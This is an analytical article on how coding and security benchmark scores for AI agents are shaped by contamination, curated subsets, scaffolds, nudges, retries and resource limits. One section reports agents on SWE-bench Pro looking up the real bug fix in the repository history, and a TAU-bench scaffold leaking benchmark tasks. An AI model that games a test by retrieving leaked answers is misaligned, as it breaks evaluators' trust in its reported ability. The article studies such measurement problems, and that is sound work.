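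The flags are fairly reliable, as human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings sampled from SWE-bench Verified. But a company could easily defend either version of the filter, so it could pick the one that favours its own agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and published the evidence for every flag instead of a "cleaned" leaderboard.

### Contamination and selection by date

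*Contamination* means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in a model's training data. It raises the rates pₖ without making the agent better at new tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recall the original fix or the exact problem description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, and that Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to do so.

Contamination can also make broken tasks solvable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it. So a benchmark made of tasks that earlier models failed may partly reward memorization.

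The usual remedy is to use only tasks newer than the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends, because the model can't have memorised a fix written after that date. But newer tasks may also be harder or involve different kinds of flaw, so a lower score on them isn't necessarily due to contamination.

CyberChainBench has 455 attacks from before 2025 and 86 from later. Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate falls from 36.3% on the older attacks to 20.9% on the newer ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls from 39.1% to 26.7%. Huang and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause, since older attacks have more public write-ups, but they don't give the difficulty mix for each period.

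A shift toward harder cases can't easily account for the whole drop in Opus 4.7's detection rate on the newer attacks. Opus 4.7 detects 34.1% of medium cases and 26.2% of hard ones. Even if the newer attacks included all 61 hard cases and the other 25 were medium, the weighted average would be about 28%, well above the actual 20.9%. For Gemini, the same mix would give 25%, which could in principle account for its drop, but it is very unlikely that all the hard cases are among the newer attacks.

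Exploit scores fall much less between the two periods, which also fits contamination. A write-up typically names the type of flaw and the function, which is the whole answer in the detection task but is already provided in the exploit task. SCONE-bench has a similar result. Three models together exploited 19 of the 34 contracts attacked after March 2025 (56%), according to CyberInsider. Ten models together exploited 51% of all 405 contracts.

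Other differences between old and new attacks, such as the type of flaw or the complexity of the contracts, could still affect the scores. The cutoff date is also doubtful. Huang and colleagues treat every attack from 2025 onwards as newer than the training data of all the models they tested. But Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who built SCONE-bench, give a cutoff of June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.7. Some of the "new" attacks may therefore have been in Opus 4.7's training data, in which case the drop understates the effect of contamination.

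The Linux kernel study made a more careful comparison by checking that bugs from before and after the cutoff were similar. Fixes of only one to five lines made up 42% of the older fixes and 47% of the newer ones. Gemini 3 Pro stopped 77.8% of the older crashes and 72.9% of the newer ones, and the share of its patches that were essentially identical to the developer's fix fell from 16.7% to 13.6%. The second drop is larger in relative terms, as we'd expect if the model remembered some of the fixes. The study's abstract reports an advantage of "up to 25%" on older bugs, but this is also a relative figure. The largest gap is about 7 percentage points (33.0% against 26.3%, counting the best of ten attempts).

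Comparing old and new tasks within each difficulty class is better still. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, does this for two agents and finds no consistent advantage on older tasks. But it has only 40 tasks, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

The absence of a drop in scores on problems published after a model's training cutoff is also weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which scores fall after the cutoff. The drop disappeared with the reworded problems, although models might have seen the original problems in training.

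Benchmark developers can avoid relying on dates by creating new flaws. CWE-bench uses vulnerabilities inserted into real open-source projects and keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private, so those tasks have no published fix for a model to recall. Inserting flaws also lets developers control the mix. But flaws inserted on purpose may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

### Curated subsets

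The best argument for a curated subset is that its grades are more valid. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI dropped the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the subset.

That rise could have come from a higher share of easy tasks (a change in wₖ) or from the removal of tasks that no agent could fairly pass (a change in pₖ). OpenAI separated the two by comparing success rates within each difficulty class. The rates rose within classes, so an easier mix can't fully explain the rise. SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that was easier by design, had higher overall scores but roughly the same rates within each class, as expected from an easier mix.

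The filter also removed tasks that GPT-4o could solve. If 31.7% of SWE-bench tasks pass the review and GPT-4o solves a third of those, they account for 10.5 points of its original 16% score. The other 5.5 points must come from the rejected tasks, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of them. OpenAI describes the filter as probably overzealous.

The main argument against curated subsets is that their success rates may not carry over to real work. Reviewers screening tasks for SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, with some overlap. Removing the tasks with unfair tests loses no useful information, because tests that reject correct fixes don't measure an agent's ability. But vague bug reports are a normal part of a programmer's job, so a company that gives an agent its own unedited bug reports should expect a lower success rate than the agent's score on SWE-bench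 Verified.

Developers can reduce the problem by publishing the success rate and number of tasks for each kind of task, so that readers can apply their own weights. For example, a security firm might expect 20% of its contracts to be easy, 30% medium and 50% hard. Weighted this way, CyberChainBench's detection rates would give Codex with GPT-5.5 a score of 33.1% and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.7%, a much clearer lead than in the published totals. However, the estimate depends heavily on only 61 hard cases, and reweighting cannot make up for a kind of task that the benchmark left out.

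The right weights also change over time as developers fix old flaws and attackers find new methods. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods that is updated as people's spending changes. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a second set from recent vulnerabilities. Reporting the two scores separately would make sense, because in a combined score a change in the tasks could look like a change in the agents.

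## How much the scaffold changes the score

Published comparisons that hold the model and the tasks fixed report score differences between scaffolds from zero to almost 48 percentage points. The largest differences come from 2025 models in scaffolds that were poorly suited to the tasks. For models from the second half of 2026 in well-built scaffolds, most differences on large task sets are under five points, though a few pairings of model and scaffold score much higher or lower.

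### How a scaffold affects a run

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies coding agents along twelve dimensions, based on their source code. Five choices come up repeatedly in experiments: what stays in the model's context, which tools the model has, what happens after an error, whether the agent checks its work, and when it stops.

A model's context window is the most text it can receive at each step. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two versions of a scaffold on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a window of 20,480 tokens. The first version sent the full history. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 tasks, compared with 43 for the first. With a wide window, the two versions scored about the same.

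Few people would run a current agent in such a small window. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the text Claude Code sends with every step comes to 16,600 tokens before any work begins. The paper also tested mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that never shortens the history. With the small model Qwen3.8-27B, the history outgrew the window in 11 of 45 trials on hard tasks. Scaffolds that do shorten the history also failed most of those tasks, so the overflow had little effect on the score.

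Extra tools can have little effect on the score. mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, while Claude Code also has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. When Liu and Han removed either the editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of the same 45, changed by at most one. Tools can also cause failures. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that two scaffolds gave agents a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with the wrong copy, the grader crashed, and the trial counted as a failure.

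Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a reply that is cut off because it reaches the limit on reply length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but the open-source scaffold OpenCode does not. With Qwen3.8-27B on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenCode scored 70.1% and Claude Code 78.2%. In 34 of the OpenCode trials, the last reply was cut off, and 33 of those trials failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 of 146 trials, which fits the explanation that cut-off replies lowered its score but could still be chance.

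Some scaffolds encourage the agent to check its work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminus-2 as a fixed sequence of planning, executing and completing, with no built-in step for checking and correcting. Claude Code and Codex leave more room for revision. A model in Terminus-2 can still run tests, but it has to issue the commands itself.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, had a language model read transcripts from three benchmarks. Agents that took explicit steps to verify a result, such as writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This correlation doesn't show that checking causes success, because an agent close to a solution has more to check. Dan and colleagues controlled for the scaffold, the programming language and the length of the run, and found that the odds of success were still roughly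 twice as high when an agent ran tests after its last edit.

Finally, the scaffold affects how a run ends. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran 50 tasks in three open-source scaffolds with two models. OpenHands-SDK tended to keep working and submit plausible but wrong solutions, 6 with one model and 8 with the other. Goose never did this, and usually stopped without committing to an answer. Both kinds of failure score zero, but a user who trusts a wrong solution is worse off than one who gets no answer.

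Zhang and colleagues, who argue that evaluators should disclose the scaffold, tested several of these mechanisms together. They built three versions of a scaffold and ran each of three models twice with each version on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The second version compresses the context, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed tool calls. The third adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state.

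| Model | Minimal version | With compression and retries | With checks and recovery too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

All three models gained 8.5 to 13 points overall, but Kimi K2.6 gained mostly from the first step and GLM-5.1 mostly from the second. Each step bundles several changes, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The minimal version has no retries, which makes it a low starting point.

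### ReAct, Triframe, Codex CLI and Claude Code

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has compared two of its own scaffolds with two commercial ones. Suppose an agent in each scaffold has to find out why a program fails a test.

In ReAct, the model chooses one action, such as running a test, reads the output, and then chooses the next. Triframe makes many model calls for each action. One call suggests a strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated action.

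Codex CLI is close to ReAct. It runs a simple loop, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs a simple loop, but it can start subagents, which are agents with narrower jobs. In the example, it might start one to search the code for every use of the failing function.

Both commercial products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also optimised its product for its own models, while METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any model family.

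### Large differences on 2025 models

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It also reports that scaffolds matter more for weaker models. These figures are maximums, so the difference between two typical scaffolds is smaller. The maximum also tends to grow as evaluators try more scaffolds.

Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds more systematically for their project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They ran 21,730 trials with nine models, mostly from 2025, on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they ran every model both in a scaffold specialised for that kind of task and in a generalist scaffold, which has the same setup for every benchmark. They ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 12 comparisons on each of these two benchmarks.

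The specialised scaffold won 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, the 50-task subset, and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers from their code. If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, 11 or more wins would happen about 0.3% of the time, and 9 or more about 7% of the time. The comparisons share tasks and models, so the true probabilities are somewhat higher. The evidence that the specialised scaffold is better is strong on SWE-bench Verified Mini but only suggestive on CORE-Bench Hard.

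Zhang and colleagues cite HAL scores on the 50-task subset that differ widely between scaffolds: 68% and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 46% and 12% for GPT-5. For o4-mini the difference is nearly 48 points. A 34-point difference is 17 of the 50 tasks, far too many to explain by chance.

### The two SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5

A widely cited example comes from SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly scores 45.9% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues cite both scores and credit them to a leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells a code-search tool for agents.

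The lower number comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official leaderboard, which lists the model at 45.89%, with a margin of ±3.60 points. The higher number is harder to trace. A chart by Quesma (2026) lists it in April 2026 as self-reported, and no first-hand account of the run seems to be public.

*Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports another measurement of the same combination. Augment Code, the company that makes the coding agent Auggie, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in three products on all 731 tasks.

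| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5's score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.89% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.75% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.21% | Joobandi |
| Auggie | 51.80% | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Quesma, as self-reported |

The two Claude Code scores are 5.7 points apart, more than the 3.9 points between the lower score and Scale Labs' result. Augment Code had a commercial reason to prefer low scores for its rivals, and whoever reported the 55.4% may have had a reason to prefer a high score.

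Zhang and colleagues point out that the scores of six leading models span only 4.9 points in the standard scaffold, about half of the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gains from Claude Code. If Augment Code's figure is used instead, the gain is 3.9 points, which is less than the spread between models and small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the scaffold matters more than the model.

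### Small differences between established scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex CLI would beat its own scaffolds. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half of the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI and Triframe.

METR compared the scaffolds using a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both time horizons for each sample. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were nearly even. Codex CLI beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better for GPT-5. Neither difference is statistically significant.

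METR looked for problems that might have lowered the commercial scaffolds' scores. It re-scored some correct answers that the grader had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. It also gave Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR still considers its connection to the two products a bit rough, and thinks better prompting might moderately improve their scores.

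Vats and Golev (ICML 2026 workshop) also found small differences in scores. They ran two models once in each of three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Even that 8-point difference is only four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points.

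Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with both models. This ratio is hard to believe, because Goose's reported total works out at roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, although agents normally send the whole history again with every turn. Even mini-SWE-agent, whose instructions are very short, sends about 800 tokens of instructions at each step. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out most of the repeated text. They mention differences in how tokens are counted as one possible cause, but consider the ratio robust.

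Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's token counts and the model companies' list prices. The most expensive of their three scaffolds cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but less than 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are more believable, and the difference with GLM-5.3-Flash is still large enough to matter to a buyer, since the extra spending brought no detectable gain in solved tasks.

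### Measurements on late-2026 models

Liu and Han also provide the best evidence on newer models, because they repeated identical runs, which shows how much of a difference between scaffolds could be ordinary variation. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access. The table gives one number per run for four of these models on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take a human developer over an hour.

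| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

No scaffold is best for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 does no better in Claude Code, its developer's own product, than in a minimal scaffold. On 391 of the other tasks, which are mostly easier, it scores 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% and 93.4% in two other scaffolds, but the difference is not significant after Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons.

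They also counted the tasks that changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the model altered the result on 26% of tasks. Changing the scaffold typically altered 13%, the same share as repeating a run, so the effect of switching between good scaffolds was hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation.

Dan and colleagues ran three models in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3. The difference was 7.5 points for Inkling, a weaker model, which scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode.

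The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left almost no room for a scaffold to help. The 51 hardest tasks left more room. Kimi K3 solved 41 of them in Pi and 45 in each of the other scaffolds (a difference of 8 percentage points), and Inkling solved between 21 and 32 (22 points). GLM-5.3 stayed at 43 or 44. Scaffolds that barely change scores on an easy benchmark may therefore still change them substantially on a hard one.

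### Why the results disagree

A poor baseline explains much of the disagreement. GPT-5 scored 12% in HAL's generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model, scores about 60% on the public leaderboard for the full SWE-bench Verified. The task sets differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. More likely, GPT-5 and the generalist scaffold worked badly together. Replacing a scaffold brings a larger gain when the old one wasted most of the model's ability.

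A simple scaffold can be a strong baseline. ReAct and mini-SWE-agent are among the simplest scaffolds, and both are competitive with Claude Code. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and METR used those pairings. It therefore compared both Claude Code and Codex CLI with what was probably the stronger of its two scaffolds for the model in question.

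A low score is sometimes caused by the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, rather than by the scaffold itself. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues (2026) in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

Lewis's result depends on a short context window, and most recent comparisons use much larger ones. Dan and colleagues gave their three models windows of one million tokens. Context management should matter again on tasks long enough to fill such a window, but the benchmarks discussed here have few tasks that long.

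Scores also depend on how well the scaffold fits the task. HAL's specialised scaffolds include instructions and tools for the kind of task in the benchmark. Claude Code and Codex CLI are built for developers who check in and reply, whereas METR's agents work alone. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex CLI often ended with an offer of further help, although nobody was there to accept it. METR's result doesn't show whether these products would do better with a person present.

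Small samples can hide real differences. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison of single runs on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Vats and Golev found no significant difference on 50 tasks, but they could have missed a fairly large one. A single run can also suggest an effect that isn't there. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that would have been significant on its own. Over both runs, no difference was significant.

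HAL's largest differences are too big to be noise, so they are probably real but specific to its generalist scaffold. For a strong current model with a large context window and a scaffold that works properly on the benchmark, it is more reasonable to expect a difference of a few points. The difference could be larger for weaker models or harder tasks.

### The best scaffold depends on the model

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model. HAL found one on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, which controls the browser through automation software, and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would therefore have underrated one group of models.

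Kapoor and colleagues also use this benchmark to show how much scaffolds affect cost. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, with accuracy only two points apart. This comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the two runs also used different models with different prices.

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on 445 tasks, probably because of the cut-off replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. This lead appeared in both runs, but it is harder to interpret than the deficit because it is the largest of many differences on a small task set and shrinks to less than two points on the 445 other tasks.

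Other late-2026 studies also report that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied only the scaffold setting on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet in another, and came last in a third. However, these changes in order amount to a few tasks, and the study estimates that a single run can vary by about two tasks.

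A scaffold might also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates an 84% probability that results on individual tasks vary more between scaffolds than between models. Liu and Han found no such pattern in tasks that only one of two scaffolds solved in each of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times on 5 tasks, and a different one succeeded each time on 7, about what chance would produce. The sample is small and covers only two models, and 84% is not a high probability, so the question remains open.

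### Scaffolds that leak the answers

A scaffold can also raise a score by giving the agent access to the answers. TAU-bench tests customer-service agents on tasks such as changing airline bookings. Its official code includes a "few-shot" scaffold, which shows the model worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues ran this scaffold as part of HAL, then analysed the transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search agent transcripts for behaviour the user describes.

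The analysis showed that the worked examples included actual tasks from the benchmark, so an agent could do well by following an example of the same task it was given. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs, but they excluded all of the scaffold's results, leaving only the generalist scaffold for TAU-bench. The scores alone would not have exposed the leak, because a leak raises scores just as a good scaffold does. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the affected file belongs to the airline tasks, so the leak may not extend to the retail tasks.

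SWE-bench Pro had a less obvious leak because its containers held each project's full version history, including the later change that fixed the bug. Morph describes a March 2026 bug report in which an agent running in mini-SWE-agent looked up the fix on 21 of 100 tasks. The older SWE-agent scaffold hides the history folder when an agent lists files, so agents using that scaffold were less likely to find the folder.

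This complicates comparisons on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which mixes the two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.89% in SWE-agent. The six-point difference may come partly from the newer model, partly from the scaffold, and partly from agents looking up answers. According to Morph, Scale has not disclosed whether its mini-SWE-agent runs used a version with the leak closed. SWE-Bench Pro V2 removes the fixes from the history and blocks internet access, so the differences between scaffolds that Dan and colleagues found can't come from agents looking up the fix.

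## Human nudges, retries and resource limits

A score can change even when the named model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. The evaluator might prompt a stalled agent to continue, count the best of several attempts, or allow more time and memory. Companies can also use one name for two versions of a model. Headlines rarely include these details, though some affect scores more than the choice between two good scaffolds.

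### Nudges in ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far agents get in exploiting 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The agent receives the vulnerable code and the patch. A program checks which of 16 capabilities the agent has demonstrated, from reaching the faulty code to full control of the V8 process. Each model had three trials per vulnerability, with up to 300 turns per trial. A turn is one round of reasoning plus one tool call.

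Every model ran both with and without "nudges", which are automatic messages from the scaffold, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* described them as occasional human hints. After 50 turns without a submission, the scaffold prompts the agent to submit what it has. When 75% of the turns are gone, it sends the number remaining and a suggestion to consolidate. If the agent stops early, the scaffold prompts it to continue. These messages contain no information about the vulnerability, unlike the hints in EVMbench.

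The table gives the average number of capabilities per trial and total spending, both from Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* website. Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was not publicly available at the time.

| Model and scaffold | Score unaided | Score with nudges | Spending unaided | Spending with nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, benchmark's scaffold | 9.55 | 9.90 | $25,083 | $36,428 |
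| GPT-5.5, Codex | 4.30 | 5.51 | $1,255 | $3,075 |
| GPT-5.5, benchmark's scaffold | 3.76 | 4.44 | $6,322 | $8,224 |

The Decoder's headline comparison, 9.90 capabilities for Claude Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, uses a different scaffold for each model. When both run in the benchmark's own scaffold with nudges, they score 9.90 and 4.44, so the lead grows from 4.4 capabilities to 5.5. Claude Mythos Preview leads under every combination, even if it runs unaided and GPT-5.5 gets both Codex and nudges.

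Nudges helped GPT-5.5 more than Claude Mythos Preview, whose gain of 0.35 could easily be chance. Claude Mythos Preview reached full control on 18 vulnerabilities without nudges, 16 with them, and 21 in at least one condition. It therefore succeeded on 13 in both conditions, 5 only without nudges and 3 only with them. The Decoder reported 21 as the result with nudges, but that figure combines both conditions, for a total of six trials per vulnerability.

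Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with nudges, reaching the middle of the five tiers on 8 vulnerabilities instead of 16. But errors from the model's host, which ended trials early, roughly tripled, and the leaderboard shows no capabilities for the nudged model on 11 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Much of the drop may therefore come from failed connections rather than from the model's response to the nudges.

Nudges also cost money because they keep agents working. They raised spending by 45% for Claude Mythos Preview and by 145% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, so part of any gain comes from the larger budget. The spending figure for Claude Mythos Preview is an estimate.

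The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could close the performance gap with more computing power, since the nudged Claude Mythos Preview runs cost about twelve times as much as GPT-5.5's in Codex. The table gives little support for this, because GPT-5.5 cost far more in the benchmark's scaffold than in Codex and scored lower. Lee and Brumley also doubt that the turn limit held the weaker models back, because their trials stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. This isn't decisive, since an agent can give up on something it could have done. In the benchmark's scaffold, nudges raised the number of vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier from 13 to 22. More persistence clearly helped, but not enough to bring it near Claude Mythos Preview.

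Accounts of who ran the tests are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the company ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The benchmark's website gives the same account, but the benchmark's paper says Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. Automatic grading leaves little room for bias, but Lee and Brumley have published full transcripts only for public models, so outsiders can check GPT-5.5's trials more thoroughly than Claude Mythos Preview's.

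The evaluator's account can also affect security scores. Lee and Brumley belonged to OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for security researchers, and they warn that some models may refuse the same tasks on an ordinary account. CWE-bench, which tests finding and repairing flaws, counts a refusal as a failure, so the same model could score lower on an ordinary account.

### Success on one attempt and on several

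The score *pass@1* is the chance of success on a single attempt, averaged over tasks. The score *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 20%, five attempts give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

That result holds for one task, or for a benchmark whose tasks are all equally hard for the agent. If the agent instead has a 40% chance of solving each task in one half of the benchmark and no chance on the rest, its pass@1 is still 20%, but its pass@5 is only 46%. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@5 is also 20%.

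The correct calculation applies the formula to each task and then averages:

pass@k = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Putting the average p into the formula gives a higher number unless all the pᵢ are equal, because it gives every task the same middling success rate, where retries help more. Extra attempts bring diminishing returns on a task the agent usually solves and nothing on one it can't solve.

The error can be measured on CWE-bench, where Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran every agent four times on each of the 250 tasks. The last column of the table shows the simple formula's prediction from pass@1.

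| Model | Cost per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Predicted pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.85 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3.87 | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.04 | 57.6% | 73.6% | 96.8% |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.37 | 45.6% | 60.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $2.06 | 45.4% | 64.8% | 91.1% |

The predictions are 20 to 31 points too high. Agents with nearly the same pass@1 also gain different amounts from retries. Qwen 3.8 Max gains 19.4 points and Mistral Large 4 gains 14.8, though their pass@1 scores differ by 0.2 points.

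The difference comes from how consistent each agent is. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, failed all four on 68, and had mixed results on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks, so it had more to gain from retries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92 tasks and overtook GPT-6 Astra at four attempts, but by only two tasks.

The share of tasks passed on all four attempts matters to someone who needs an agent to work every time. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 on that measure, 55.2% to 52.8%, so the ranking of these two agents depends on whether they must pass a task every time or only once.

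Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, but this helps a user only if they can recognize the successful attempt. An attacker trying to drain a smart contract can check whether the money arrived. A developer with four proposed repairs usually has no hidden set of exploits to test them against, and might well choose a bad one. Pass@k is therefore a better guide to the risk from attackers who can retry freely than to the value of an agent that repairs code. It overestimates even an attacker's chance of success if a failed attempt alerts the target.

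### Mixed values of k

Comparisons of security scores can mix different values of k. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most report pass@1, but Epoch AI uses pass@8 for SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can exploit smart contracts, and OpenAI reports pass@12 for one set of challenges and pass@16 for another. This matters little as long as every model has the same k on a given benchmark, but it means the percentages can't be used to compare one benchmark with another.

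Epoch AI describes SCONE-bench as having 405 contracts and gives Claude Mythos Preview a score of 100%. But according to Cheng and colleagues, the model exploited every contract in an updated version with only 12, with up to eight trials per contract.

The number of trials behind a pass@k score can also be larger than k. If c of n trials succeed, the usual estimate is the chance that k trials drawn at random include a success:

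1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With one success in 16 trials, pass@12 is 75%. OpenAI, as quoted by Epoch AI, says it runs 16 trials and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means choosing the most favourable 12, a single success counts as 100%, and the score is equivalent to pass@16.

Repeated runs can also inflate a score labeled pass@1. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The pass@1 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A company that ran its agent several times and published only the best run could gain a few points without the result showing any retries.

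### Memory, time and internet access

An agent works inside a container with a fixed amount of memory and processing power. If a program it starts exceeds the memory limit, even briefly, the system may kill the container, and the trial then fails even if the agent's plan was good.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports how resource limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic ran the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks under six resource settings. The score differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and most generous settings (p < 0.01), which is more than the gap between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

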